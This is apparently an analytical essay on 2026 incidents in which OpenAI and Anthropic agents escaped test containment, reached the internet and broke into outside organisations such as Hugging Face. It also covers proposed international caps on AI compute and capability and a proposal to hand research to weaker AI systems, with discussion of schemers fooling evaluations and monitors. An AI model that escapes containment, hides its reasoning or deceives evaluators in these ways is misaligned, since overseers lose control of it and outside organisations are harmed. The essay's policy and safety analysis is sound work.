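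In November, OpenAI introduced a central system that can stop any of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Any task in which a model acts as an agent now also needs an approved safety case, The Insider reports. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and set out its approach to risk the next day in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Meanwhile, in interviews with Axios summarised in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control in internal tests. Some of these models may never be released, and people at the companies were discussing whether to keep future models internal or stop training more advanced ones, though neither company had decided on a general halt. Pachocki went further than in September and proposed that developers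 agree on a common limit on capability until they could monitor their models better.

### Which mistakes the evidence supports

OpenAI's clearest mistake was overestimating its containment, and this conclusion does not require guessing at a model's intentions or abilities. OpenAI believed that the test environment would hold, but agents got out of it. Agents had already gotten out during training runs in May and a test in June, and they did so again in September after two months of repairs. OpenAI's own agents found further ways out during the second pause.

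The evidence that OpenAI reacted too late is almost as strong.

| What agents did | Date | When OpenAI acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from training runs | By 26 May | A team noticed at around the same time, but the wider investigation began on 19 July | About 54 days |
| Took control of an internal service | 26 June | An alert came on 27 June, but responders found the break-in on 5 July | 9 days |
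| Reached the internet after the restart | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Reached the internet again (one research model) | 20 September | Apparently within a day | Up to 1 day |

OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The two failures need different remedies. In July, the monitors did not cover the tests, so better coverage would probably have helped. In May and June, people had already seen the problem, but the information did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the work. More monitoring would have given the same staff more alerts to misjudge. OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must respond to a warning and who can approve a restart.

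The restart on 7 July also came too early. Responders had blocked the route they knew about, and agents found a new one within a day. The leaders who handled the incident may have made a reasonable decision given what they knew, but others at OpenAI knew more. One team had seen agents communicating and using the internet in May, and the responders to the June alert had also found the message board.

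The case against the August restart is much weaker. The September incident came 23 days later, but press reports describe the system involved only as a research model, so it may have had nothing to do with the large run that OpenAI had restarted. OpenAI also caught the incident quickly. Anyone who expected no more escapes would say the company restarted too soon. OpenAI could answer that it restarted because it could now detect and stop an escape, and that it did so in September. The disagreement is about how much failure a company should tolerate, which also helps determine its maximum controllable capability.

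It is uncertain whether OpenAI underestimated its models' capability. It had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. It described the July incident as an attack that succeeded against well-defended systems without human direction, which comes close to the Critical threshold. But Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The research model accounted for most of the rest, and it is conjecture that this model would have rated Critical by itself. The rating also concerns what one model can do, whereas these agents shared their discoveries, and OpenAI acknowledges that this cooperation let them achieve far more than any one of them could have alone. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that tests designed for isolated agents were a poor guide to what hundreds of them could do together.

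The way OpenAI tested its models made all these mistakes more dangerous. A company removes safeguards to learn the most a model can do, so it has the least control over a new model while it is still finding out how capable the model is. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The same model could be below the limit of control in a product and above it in a test, so a company that plans to use new models for safety research has to set the limit for the test first.

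### Anthropic's incidents and its changed pledge

Other AI companies had similar problems. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests, going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Containment of agents during testing seems to have been weak across the industry, so one company's carelessness is a poor explanation for these incidents.

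Anthropic also paused some of its work. In August it halted external cybersecurity tests and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had caused the delay and the company had decided to require more safety and alignment than it had. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

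Anthropic made these decisions when it was no longer bound to. In February 2026 it had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge depended only on Anthropic's safeguards, which the company could assess for itself. Under the new policy, a company with dangerous gaps in its safeguards may continue development because a rival is close behind.

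A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one does not, the careless one will soon have the most capable model, and the pause may have made the world less safe. But the condition is most likely to permit scaling when competition is strongest, which is also when every company is most tempted to overrate its safeguards. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can still stop without a binding pledge, but outsiders have less reason to count on it doing so.

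### How competition can bias the judgement

No public evidence shows that commercial pressure caused the July restart or any other particular decision at OpenAI. There are still good reasons to expect it to affect such decisions, even if everyone involved is honest.

A company pays the full cost of a pause but only part of the cost of an accident. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company $100 million, and continuing carries a 5% risk of an incident that would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The company's expected loss from continuing is $25 million, which is less than the cost of pausing. Society's expected loss is $275 million, so pausing is clearly better overall. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have caused damage at other organisations, though none of it was on the scale of this invented example.

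The risk is also greater when several companies each have to make this judgement. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The others then face a competitor with a better model, which gives them a new reason to reconsider their caution, so the most optimistic company can end up determining how fast they all move.

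Pressure can also affect which evidence people look for. Staff who want to resume a project may stop investigating once they have fixed the flaw that caused the last failure, while staff who want to keep it paused would keep looking for others. OpenAI's July repairs fit the first pattern, but tired responders who did not know about the message board would probably have made the same repairs. In September the company looked for other flaws before restarting and found several. Commercial stakes were high throughout. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share listing on 19 November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay.

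### Whether OpenAI corrected its limit

The same events support a more favourable reading. OpenAI found that its agents were responsible for the July breach, said so the next day and published a detailed account five weeks later. It accepted expensive delays and stopped using the model responsible. Detection time fell from weeks to about a day, and the company then held back a new model because of safety test results. It had responded similarly earlier in the year, when a model built for long tasks behaved badly in limited internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's tests before deployment had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new tests based on them. On this view, nobody can know the limit of control in advance, and a good developer finds it by making small mistakes and responding to them.

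This is right about the direction of change, but the way the corrections came about is less reassuring. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, and OpenAI made its largest improvements only after outsiders had suffered damage. The company fairly calls the incident a "warning shot", but it had not stopped after internal warnings in May and June.

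OpenAI was also lucky in its agents' goals. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They left thousands of readable traces and crashed an internal service, whereas scheming agents would have had a reason to work quietly and avoid anything that might lead to a pause. Correcting a limit after each failure works only if people notice the failures and can recover from them, and both become less likely as systems grow more capable.

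Outsiders cannot yet tell how far OpenAI's containment has improved, because most of the evidence comes from the company. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI's latest restart depends on the claim that agents can no longer easily get out without its monitors noticing, and such a review could test that claim.

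## Two proposed international limits: a cap on computing power and a cap on capability

Competition can lead companies to set their own limits too high. Governments could change this by setting one limit for every developer. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit on computing power that many models had already passed. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would instead let capability rise for several more years, hold it near the level of the best human experts, and use systems at that level for safety research.

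### MIRI's cap on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft text for an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, used to train a model.

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities. A run of this size takes about a week on 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.
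- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must submit their code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing. (The commentary describes this band as needing only a report, but the article itself requires approval.)
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. So is any further training of an existing model that takes more than 10^23 FLOP.

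Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. People can work out the size of a training run in advance.

The cap is low to leave room for error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. It is therefore far below any plausible estimate of Max-C.

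To enforce the cap, governments would find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site within 120 days. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register and coordinate inspections, while the US and China continued their own intelligence work. The technical body could propose new thresholds, but either the US or China could veto them. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately for 30 days.

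The agreement would leave more AI labour for safety research than one might expect from the cap, because people could keep running existing models of any size. If governments had signed it in the summer of 2026, researchers could have kept using the model that Chen and colleagues used to work on ten alignment failures. But they would not have got a better model, and the limit on further training would have restricted their efforts to get better research from the existing one. The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations and other work it considered safe.

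Even this much AI labour might not remain available. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models. Their draft agreement covers only training. Given how much AI already speeds up work at Anthropic, an agreement signed today might need to cover both.

The MIRI researchers accept the loss because they doubt that systems weak enough to be safe could solve the hardest problems in alignment. Scher and colleagues think the strategy might work for a sufficiently cautious developer but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

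### How a fixed cap drifts

A cap on FLOP gets looser as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what used to take

10^24 × g^t FLOP.

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate of 3 for g. The table also shows an assumed rate of 6, in case AI speeds up the research.

| Years after signing | What a 10^24 run achieves at 3x a year | What it achieves at 6x a year |
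|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

At the slower rate, a developer could legally train a model equal to DeepSeek-V3 after one year. To hold permitted capability steady for three years, governments would have to cut the cap to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the slower rate or 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP at the faster one. The lower cap is less than half the computing power the draft lets anyone use without oversight.

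Drift also undermines the rule on chips. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a small undeclared cluster is of little use for illegal training. After three years, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 27 days at the slower rate of drift, or in less than four days at the faster rate.

The draft's main answer to the drift is to have governments ban the research that causes it, namely work on better training algorithms. They would look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Training runs in the monitored band could use only methods on an approved list, so a new method would be evidence of illegal research. The technical body would also test models from that band and could propose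 lower thresholds if the models were more capable than expected.

Lowering the thresholds is the weaker remedy, because an emergency cut lapses after 30 days unless both governments agree to keep it. If either refuses, the cap returns to its old level while the capability it permits keeps growing. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The ban on research therefore has to work almost perfectly, or the governments have to agree quickly to lower the cap each time it fails.

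### Plan A's cap on capability

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes its course in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

- In the late 2020s, the US and China agree to regulate AI jointly. They locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. All new training stops for a time, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*.
- In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together.
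- In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop at about the level of top human geniuses and put the systems to work on alignment.
- Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give them control over a few decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

Alexander says the research at the genius level would take about ten years, although these dates leave closer to five.

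Regulators and independent assessors examine the safety case for each new system, since no single number defines the cap on capability. Inspectors from the other country watch the data centres. Companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, so researchers anywhere can object to a dangerous method. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay secret so nobody can run a copy outside the regulated sites.

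Governments revise the rules by bargaining. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a system that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators do not, because their safety cases depend on testing a model before anyone uses it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten each other until both agree to a ban.

The final sanction is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the US would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the US could seize the Chinese centres, so China would destroy them first. The US would do the same with its centres in Mongolia, which China could seize. Each country could therefore deprive the other of its AI, but would lose its own as a result.

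Plan A leaves far more AI labour for safety research than MIRI's draft does. Alexander imagines billions of systems contributing tens of billions of researcher-years. As in the AI 2040 alignment roadmap, people rely on controlling the systems rather than trusting them while the systems do this research, but they have years for it instead of months.

Progress does not grow in proportion to researcher-years. If people still had to do a tenth of the work themselves, five years would yield at most fifty years' worth of research at today's pace, however many AI systems took part. To gain more, people would need to learn to trust the systems' judgement, so Plan A puts work on that trust near the start of the research.

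The capability cap also depends on measuring capability, which was already unreliable for GPT-5.6 Sol. A ceiling at the level of human genius would require evaluators to measure much stronger systems well enough to satisfy two rival governments. MIRI's cap avoids this problem by limiting computing power instead, but computing power matters less than capability.

### Setting the cap too low or too high

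A cap that is too low wastes AI labour, because researchers work with weaker systems than they could have controlled. Useful results then arrive later or never. If governments discover the mistake, they can raise the cap and get most of the benefit from then on.

A cap that is too high may permit a system that people cannot contain, and they may not be able to correct that mistake. They could lower the cap, but the trained system would still exist, and someone might have copied it. The system might also help developers find more efficient algorithms, which would make the remaining limits easier to evade. In the worst case, the system takes control and nobody can set a new cap. Scher and colleagues add that people cannot test in advance whether their alignment methods still work on systems able to take over.

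This difference should affect the margin. In an invented example, a government believes that the true limit of control is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120 on some scale. Each point by which the cap is too low costs one unit of research, and each point by which it is too high costs k units of harm. The expected cost is lowest where

chance that the cap is too high = 1 / (1 + k).

If both mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the best cap is 100, the middle of the range. If setting the cap too high is nine times as bad as setting it too low, the government should accept only a 10% chance of setting it too high, which puts the cap at 84. If it is 99 times as bad, the best cap is 80.4. An irreversible loss of control would justify a very large k, so the cap should be near the bottom of the range.

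Uncertainty about the true limit lowers the cap further. If the limit could be anywhere between 60 and 140, the government that chose 84 should choose 68. Better measurement would therefore let people use stronger systems for research without taking more risk.

Plan A's risk also accumulates, because the plan raises its ceiling in steps. If each step carried an independent 2% chance of passing the limit of control, twenty steps would carry a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰). To keep the total risk down, governments would have to get more cautious as the ceiling rose, or stop after fewer steps.

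The case for a very low cap assumes that the agreement lasts. Alexander notes that the US and Russian nuclear arms treaties held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If the agreement collapses after ten years, the race resumes without the safety research that stronger systems could have done in that time. Plan A says that even a well-run long pause, which it calls Plan S, could plausibly collapse within about a decade. It says people should prefer Plan S if they expect the agreement to be stable and think that stronger systems would add little to safety or too much to the risk. Its co-authors are uncertain, and one of them wrote in the AI Futures Project discussion that Plan S might even be better.

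### Breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would base the limit on "breakout time", which is how long a skilled team with ample resources would need to get from the most capable permitted system to a gravely dangerous one. A system counts as gravely dangerous if it could take over, improve itself without human help, or enable attacks with biological weapons. The proposal borrows the term from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb.

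A safe system can still leave too little breakout time, because it can help build a more capable one. Suppose systems become dangerous at 100 on some capability scale, and people working without AI advance 10 points a year. If systems at 70 make the work 1.5 times as fast, a team that starts with them reaches 100 in two years. If systems at 80 make it twice as fast, a team that starts with them needs one year. Raising the cap from 70 to 80 shortens the distance to danger by a third but halves the time other countries have to notice and respond.

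The proposal calls for an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, hoping that the true figure is at least one year. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the capability cap, restricting chips, or both. Allowing GPT-6 might be as safe as allowing only the weaker Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. The author would probably go further and destroy GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. But governments cannot take back models that anyone can download, and these were only six to eight months behind the best closed models. A breakout time of two to three years may already be impossible without severe limits on chips.

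Plan A looks risky by this standard. In its scenario without the deal, AI progresses from the level of top human experts to superintelligence in two months. A country that broke the agreement in the mid-2030s and kept its data centres might need little more than two months to do the same. Plan A therefore relies on the threat to destroy the data centres in time, and a cap well below Max-C would be unsafe if that threat failed.

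A violator would have further to go under MIRI's draft, but the draft has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out fairly quickly because the agreement lets existing chips remain. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to keep the economic benefits of current AI, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to stop a violator in time.

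### Verification and secret projects

Both proposals depend on finding chips. Plan A predicts that 98.5% of them could be located through sales records, power use and the small number of factories. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s when the world has about 200 million. With a four-hundredth of the world's computing power, the project would need more than a decade to become decisive. This estimate is reassuring if progress depends mainly on computing power.

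A discovery that made training far cheaper would shorten that decade. MIRI's draft would ban research that could lead to one, although ideas are harder for inspectors to find than data centres. Plan A would publish such research, so that companies gain less from racing to make discoveries and outsiders can call for a ban on dangerous ones. A secret project could read the same publications. Partly for that reason, Plan A would increase capability mainly by adding computing power, which such a project cannot copy.

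One reader of the announcement wanted governments to require security clearances for researchers and punish anyone who spread new methods. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, had raised concerns about such restrictions. One objection in the discussion was that if the American and Chinese governments both had a very efficient method and the public did not, each could use it without the other knowing. Publishing the method would not prevent this, but more people would know about the danger and could argue for tighter rules.

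Thorough inspection cannot guarantee good decisions. In many of the failures that the scenario's appendix describes, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or officials approve safety cases because they want their own projects to succeed. Similarly, OpenAI's staff noticed agents getting out before the Hugging Face breach, but the work continued.

Monitoring on this scale could also give governments access to almost everything people do with AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan's privacy protections are weak because nothing forces either government to keep them. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A would still work if much more AI use were private, and that other ways of developing AI would lead to worse surveillance. A government could still accept the inspections and later drop the privacy rules.

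### Growth of computing power during a pause

Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres while limiting capability. This gives safety researchers more AI labour, but it also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. If computing power doubled every year for ten years, a training run that once took a year could in principle take about nine hours. Countries would leave the agreement much better equipped for a race than when they joined.

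Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, partly accepts this objection. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, he thinks the expansion makes sense only if fast scaling has large benefits, verification is reliable, and the data centres would really be destroyed if the deal ended. The last condition is the hardest to test beforehand. A government in a crisis might hesitate to destroy the basis of its economy, or its rival might seize the chips intact.

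A commenter on the announcement suggested restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, and guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. The restriction would leave less computing power for a race, but also less AI labour for safety research, and more efficient algorithms would gradually make small secret projects more dangerous.

### Whether governments would agree

Plan A assumes that American leaders make wise decisions while other countries pursue their own interests. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president could not impose such a deal alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts would hear challenges from the owners, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. MIRI's draft would face the same obstacles, and its ban on research would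 add another.

China might not want a deal either. In the scenario, it agrees because it is falling behind, but the critic doubts that Chinese leaders would see a lead of about eight months as a mortal threat. The critic also asks why two rivals would put their economies at each other's mercy without agreeing how to settle disputes. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. One of the scenario's authors answered in the AI Futures Project discussion that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, and that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than none. This is a fair argument for some agreement, but it doesn't explain why governments would accept mutual destruction as part of it.

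Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist. They propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as concern grows. This is more realistic, but efficiency would keep improving in the meantime, so the eventual cap would have to be lower or the inspections more intrusive.

### Carlsmith on restraint

Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. In a later essay in his series on alignment, he argues that countries should at least build the ability to slow AI development, even if they are unsure whether they will need it. He argues that people who reject every form of restraint are accepting that humanity dies if safety research needs more time than a race allows.

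He also disputes the common view that each country has to race whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of extinction. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and if neither rushes it is 10%. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

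Whether restraint is worthwhile then depends on how much the country values leading. If extinction counts as 0 and a surviving world that the country leads counts as 1, rushing against a restrained rival is worth 0.5 on average, while mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world. Restraint is therefore better if the country values a shared world at more than about 0.56. Both countries could keep to a cap out of self-interest if each believes the other will. Inspections help create that belief, but, as Carlsmith acknowledges, they would not persuade a government to hold back if it thinks the risk of extinction is negligible.

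He worries about how restraint would work in practice. An international regime could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or give an advantage to authoritarian states that cheat. A badly run pause could cause a backlash, and progress that builds up during it could arrive all at once when it ends. He thinks these drawbacks could sometimes outweigh the benefits, even while a serious risk of misalignment remains. The simplest ban also makes it hard to do the safety research that a pause is supposed to allow. On this point his view is closer to Plan A than to MIRI's draft, though Plan A's joint regime involves more of the centralisation he worries about.

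### American and Chinese policy at the end of 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly committed to either cap. The American AI Action Plan still aims to accelerate innovation, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. In September, the US announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, Axios reported. The think tank IFP wants the American government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Either cap would need such verification, and the two countries could begin preparing it before they agree on where to set the limit.

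## The proposal to hand work to weaker AI systems early

Without an international limit, the leading AI company may have only a few months before a competitor builds something dangerous. If it spends those months close to the limit of control, people have to check most of what its systems produce, which slows the research. The AI 2040 roadmap draws on *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 Redwood Research essay in which Greenblatt and Julian Stastny propose an alternative. A company in a hurry would stop training more capable systems soon after it had some that could take over the work, establish that those systems were trustworthy, and then let them work largely unchecked.

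Greenblatt and Stastny think this is probably the best strategy for a company that can't get more time, but they write that a rushed handoff carries huge risks and that they would much prefer to have longer. Most of the essay assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming. It focuses on how to get competent, well-meaning work from AI on problems where people can't check the answers.

### The argument

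A later summary by another writer adds figures to the argument. It imagines a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, whose systems are good at programming and other work that people can check easily. Tests have found no serious misalignment, so the systems are either broadly aligned or scheming well enough to pass. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To protect the world from a reckless competitor or a rogue AI, the company has to do a great deal of hard-to-check work, such as working out how to align much more capable systems and negotiating with governments. This might take people 25 to 125 years.
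2. If the competitor is three months away from a dangerous system, the company has to work 100 to 500 times faster than people would.
3. Checking that is close enough to contain a scheming system might allow a speed-up of about 10 times. To check conceptual work, people have to understand it, which is roughly as hard as doing it.
4. The systems therefore have to work mostly unchecked, and the company's safety depends on their not being schemers.
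5. Weaker systems are less able to deceive evaluators and are probably less likely to scheme.
6. The company should therefore hand over to the weakest systems that can do the work, which are the ones at or just above the roadmap's Min-H.

An invented example shows why a system's ability to deceive evaluators matters so much. Before any tests, a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its system is scheming. The company's tests always pass honest systems and catch 90% of schemers at this level of capability, so a system that passes has about a 6% chance of being a schemer. If a more capable schemer could fool the same tests half the time, that chance would be 25%.

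However, the company can't use systems that are too weak. Conceptual work is hard to break into small pieces for a mediocre researcher, so according to the summary, systems with noticeably worse judgement than human experts are likely to go off course. Greenblatt and Stastny aim for the level of top human experts. They think judgement comparable to that of Nate Soares of MIRI or Jared Kaplan of Anthropic would probably be good enough, although such people disagree a great deal. Where experts disagree, a company could combine several ways of reasoning. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay objected that experts act on their own views instead of doing this, and that systems modelled on them might share the bias. The reply was that the estimate already allowed for such biases.

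Greenblatt and Stastny hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which systems are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more aligned and wiser, so the first systems would not have to be perfect. They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but not that it is easy to reach. If the first systems fall short, their small mistakes could grow with each generation, and by then nobody would be checking for them.

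### Whether the systems would be fast enough

According to the summary, AI systems would do the work 1,500 to 3,000 times faster than human researchers, at least three times the speedup that even the largest workload requires. This estimate is the product of three factors. AI systems would think about 50 times faster. Using 100,000 AI workers instead of 1,000 people would make the work another 10 to 20 times faster, after allowing for large diminishing returns. Working around the clock would make it another 3 times faster.

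Bottlenecks could use up this margin. When each idea depends on the previous one, extra workers don't help, and only thinking speed and working hours count. At 50 times human speed and 3 times human working hours, three months would yield 37.5 years of progress (0.25 × 50 × 3), which covers a workload of 25 years but not one of 125. The factor of 50 may also already include the longer hours. Greenblatt and Stastny describe systems that run at about 50 times human speed for months and do perhaps a decade or two of human work, and these figures are consistent without a separate factor for hours.

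Greenblatt and Stastny give the example of a system near the minimum capability level that does the work 20 times faster than people, compared with 500 times for a more capable one. They think the difference matters little because people will need at least a few months to make the handoff safe anyway. This is true for a small workload such as one year of work, which takes 18 days at the slower speed and less than a day at the faster one. But 25 years of work takes 15 months at the slower speed and 18 days at the faster one. If the workload is as large as the summary supposes, the weaker systems have to be much faster than in this example, or the company has to find more time. Greenblatt and Stastny would answer that the first systems can themselves decide whether to hand over to faster successors, but the company's safety would then depend on that decision too.

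All these figures also hold only if the work is of expert quality. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research dropped good approaches within hours, and faster agents that did the same would still reach bad conclusions.

Human checking sets a much lower limit. In three months, people can do only three months of work, which is 1% of a 25-year workload. By the checking formula, people's share of the work must stay below 1%, however fast the systems are. The limit depends on the workload and the time available.

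| Work to do | Time available | Speed-up needed | Upper limit on people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 3 months | 10x | 10% |
| 25 years | 3 months | 100x | 1% |
| 125 years | 3 months | 500x | 0.2% |
| 25 years | 2.5 years | 10x | 10% |

If the workload is only ten times the available time, close checking may be enough, and the main reason for an early handoff disappears. The summary notes this and describes the range of 100 to 500 as an assumption. The last row of the table shows that a company or government could also reach a ratio of ten by gaining time. With two and a half years instead of three months, people could closely check the same 25 years of work.

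### How the risks compare

The company wants to minimise the total risk of a catastrophe, whether caused by its own systems or by someone else. Checking reduces the danger from its own systems but slows the work that would protect against everyone else.

The example of the 6% and 25% chances of scheming illustrates this trade. Suppose that a schemer always causes a catastrophe if nobody checks its work, and that close checking prevents this 95% of the time. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe from outside is 10% if the company finishes its work in time and 40% if it doesn't. Under close checking, the company can finish a small workload in time but not a large one.

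| Strategy | Total risk with a large workload | Total risk with a small workload |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger systems, closely checked | 41% | 11% |
| Stronger systems, unchecked | 33% | 33% |
| Weaker systems, closely checked | 40% | 10% |
| Weaker systems, unchecked | 16% | 16% |

With a large workload, an early handoff to the weaker systems is clearly the best choice. It beats checking them closely as long as the chance that they are scheming is below about 34%. Close checking is best when the workload is small, because a handoff then only adds risk. These numbers are invented. A schemer under close checking might also do bad work on purpose, which would make checking look somewhat worse. But the numbers show that someone can accept every step of the argument about deception and still reject an early handoff because they think there is less work to do or more time to do it.

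### The company's three choices

In this model, the company first decides how much of its lead to spend on training more capable systems. More capable systems do better research, but they are harder to evaluate, and training them leaves less time for everything else. The company then divides the remaining time between evaluating its systems and using them. Finally, it decides how closely people should oversee the systems while they work.

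These choices can interact badly, because each delay creates a reason to scale further, which takes more time. Suppose a company has a nine-month lead and 25 years of work to do. It plans to spend three months on training, three on evaluation and three on the work itself, for which it needs systems that are 100 times faster than people. If evaluation takes six weeks longer than planned, only six weeks remain for the work, and the company needs a speed-up of 200. If it then spends another month training systems that might manage this, two weeks remain, and it needs a speed-up of 600 and has a new, more capable system that nobody has evaluated.

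To avoid this spiral, the company has to stop training and evaluation while it still has enough time to use the systems it has. Greenblatt and Stastny would weigh how much safer another week of preparation would make the handoff against the work the systems could do in that week. They see little reason to wait if the likely failures would be harmless and easy to notice. People and AI systems could then work in parallel while the company decides whether the handoff is going well.

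The company could include a long trial project in its evaluation. If the systems will work for three months after the handoff, the trial could last a fifth as long, or 18 days. At 50 times human speed, they would do the equivalent of two and a half years of human work in that time, and the company would then only have to trust them with something five times longer. But experts might need many months to judge a project of that size. Greenblatt and Stastny expect all this testing to be "a huge mess" if the company has only a few months. One commenter suggested doing much of it in advance, for example by building high-quality sets of test cases now. Another expected people to plan the research and leave mostly its implementation to AI, which would make the handoff less complete.

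Greenblatt and Stastny also worry that companies will be biased toward further scaling. A company can excuse scaling by saying that better systems will help with safety, while an explicit handoff sounds frightening. Training a more capable system and checking it closely may therefore feel more cautious than trusting a weaker one, even when it is more dangerous.

### Training better conceptual reasoning early

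The roadmap suggests that training AI systems in conceptual reasoning might let a company hand work to them at a lower level of general capability. Suppose that, on an invented scale, systems normally become good enough for a handoff at a general capability of 100, but with this training they are good enough at 85. The training also makes them better at scheming, so that a system at 85 can scheme as well as an ordinary system at 90. The company is still safer, because without the training it would have had to trust an ordinary system at 100. It also has more time to evaluate the system and use it.

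The advantage depends on the company stopping earlier. If it scales to 100 anyway, perhaps because it set a date in advance, it gets a system that is as good at scheming as an ordinary one at 105. The work will still go better, but the company's own systems will be more dangerous.

According to the summary, only some of the improvement should carry over to scheming, because a successful schemer also needs other skills, such as thinking without leaving readable traces. This is plausible for ability, but better reasoning might also affect what a system wants to do. A commenter described systems whose aims conflict with people's but that haven't noticed the conflict because they don't reflect much on their aims. Training such a system to reason better about hard conceptual questions could turn it into a schemer. In that case, developers would want as little conceptual ability as possible at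 any given level of general capability, which is the opposite of the summary's advice.

Another commenter suggested training conceptual reasoning soon, while people can still read much of the models' thinking and the models are too weak to scheme successfully. Developers would then have a better chance of finding any new misalignment that better reasoning produced. The commenter thought better judgement would also be useful outside AI companies, since systems might advise everyone who consulted them to slow down and coordinate. But the commenter was torn, because the training would also bring systems closer to being able to take over.

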